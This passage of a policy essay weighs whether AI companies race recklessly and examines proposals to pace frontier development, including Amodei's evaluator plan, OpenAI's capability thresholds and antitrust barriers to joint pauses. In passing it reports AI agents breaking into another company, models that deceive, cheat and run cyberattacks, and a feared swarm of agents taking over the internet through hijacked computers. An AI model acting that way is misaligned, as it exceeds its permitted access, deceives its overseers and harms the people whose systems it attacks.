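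People who resign are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and those who stay have salaries and often shares to protect, so neither group is a neutral sample. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but considered current models low-risk. Staff can evidently share much of Coxon's fear about the future and still disagree about whether today's releases are reckless.

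On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how much influence staff have over releases. Safety researchers give up little influence by leaving if competition determines releases whatever staff think, but if staff can sometimes delay a launch, their departure removes the people most likely to ask for a delay.

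The companies can point to delays that set them back. OpenAI's August pause is particularly useful evidence because, as Fortune notes, OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI could have rewritten that rule or decided that Astra fell just short, but it did neither. It cited the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development".

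It is hard to say how much OpenAI lost by pausing. A two-week delay could matter a lot if a rival is two weeks behind, but little if the nearest rival needs six months. A delay shows that a company will accept some loss for safety, but not how large a loss it would accept. OpenAI also had other reasons to stop work in August. Its agents had just broken into another company, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation.

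Withheld models are ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it gained publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest technology companies. Keeping Model 2 for its own researchers may have helped Anthropic stay ahead, since competition to automate AI research can be a reason to keep a model as well as a reason to sell it.

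Even a full account of executives' motives might not settle the question, because sincere concern about safety can encourage releases just as ambition can. An executive who believes that rivals are careless has an honest reason to want their own company to stay ahead, which requires regular releases. Anthropic acknowledges part of this tension in its policy, which describes safety goals that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

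Knowing whether a developer changed its safety standard or its schedule is more useful for judging a release than knowing what its executives felt. A developer could record the date on which its safety staff considered the model ready, any later change to the requirements, and each mention of a competitor in the documents used to make the decision. An embedded evaluator could read that record and report whether a rival's launch had changed the outcome, without publishing the company's plans. After a few years of such reports, outsiders would have the pattern of dates that they lack now.

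### Proposals to slow down together

If no company wants to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly. He wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically over the summer, mainly because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors.

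Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that incident, could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak at the time to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Under his plan, developers would continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done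 so.

The first of the plan's three steps is to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

Amodei's essay is stronger evidence about competition than the resignations. As the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, he says that the industry is moving too fast and that a race driven by commercial incentives can make the risks worse. He commits Anthropic unconditionally to being inspected, but leaves limits on progress to a step that requires other companies to take part. Anthropic would probably develop AI more slowly if it had no rivals. However, this conclusion is about the pace of development, and Amodei does not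 say that Anthropic should have held back any particular model.

Other companies responded quickly. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk was also favourable, but Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei about the harm commercial incentives can do, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

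A rule that slowed every developer could benefit the leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up. But if AI speeds up AI research, the leader might pull further ahead without the rule, and would then lose the most by accepting it. It is therefore unclear whether the plan serves Anthropic's commercial interest, which is a good reason not to let the company design the limits. Outsiders can judge the plan without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

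OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. The post defends competition as a source of progress and choice, and as a protection against concentrated power. It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to people. OpenAI had already called for shared safety principles in *AI progress and recommendations*, which said the whole field might need to slow down.

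*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

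OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Companies could calculate the score cheaply, and it would be harder for a model to reach the best possible score than on an exam. The companies would have to use the same unpublished text and adjust for the different ways their models divide words.

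A perplexity limit could still miss important progress. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity score might indicate when a model needs closer examination, but it could not show whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is more directly related to the danger but much harder to measure.

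The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those details would determine whether it solved the collective action problem, since a developer that suspects its rivals of cheating still has the same reason to hurry. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of this checking, provided they could compare findings across companies and were allowed to report breaches.

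### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competitors who agree to delay their products may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds as illegal without considering the justification, and these can include agreements to limit output.

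A pause agreed between AI developers could be legally risky because it could look like an agreement among competitors about when to release products. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those details would help companies trust one another, but they would also make the pause look more like such an agreement. A vague statement of shared concern is legally safer but does much less to slow companies down.

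On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar statements won't be enough to prove this, because companies can reach the same position without agreeing to act on it. If the case goes far enough for the subscribers to obtain internal documents, those documents could show how much each company considered the others when planning releases.

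Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. An exemption is risky because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or set standards that only the largest developers can afford to meet.

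The suspicion that antitrust law is an excuse is fair for much of what the companies say they want to do. A developer doesn't need an antitrust waiver to pause on its own, as OpenAI did twice, or to give evaluators access to its models. Sharing a method for detecting jailbreaks is also much less likely to break the law than agreeing on launch dates. But the companies do face a legal problem with the measure that would most directly address competition, a binding agreement that none of them will pass a certain capability level before the others have adequate safeguards.

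*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government would not challenge. It would offer less protection for a joint pause, because customers can also bring antitrust suits, as subscribers did in the September case, and a regulator's assurance does not bind them.

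A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Developers would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their rivals, and the law would also cover companies that had refused to join the agreement. Anthropic has recommended a more limited form of outside oversight, in which third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

An American law would not bind developers abroad, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If American companies stopped improving their models and everyone else kept going at the same speed, Epoch AI's estimate implies that anyone could download a model with today's frontier hacking skills in about half a year. A slowdown only in the United States could still give defenders that half year, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would probably require his third step, an agreement with governments that have their own reasons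 to race.
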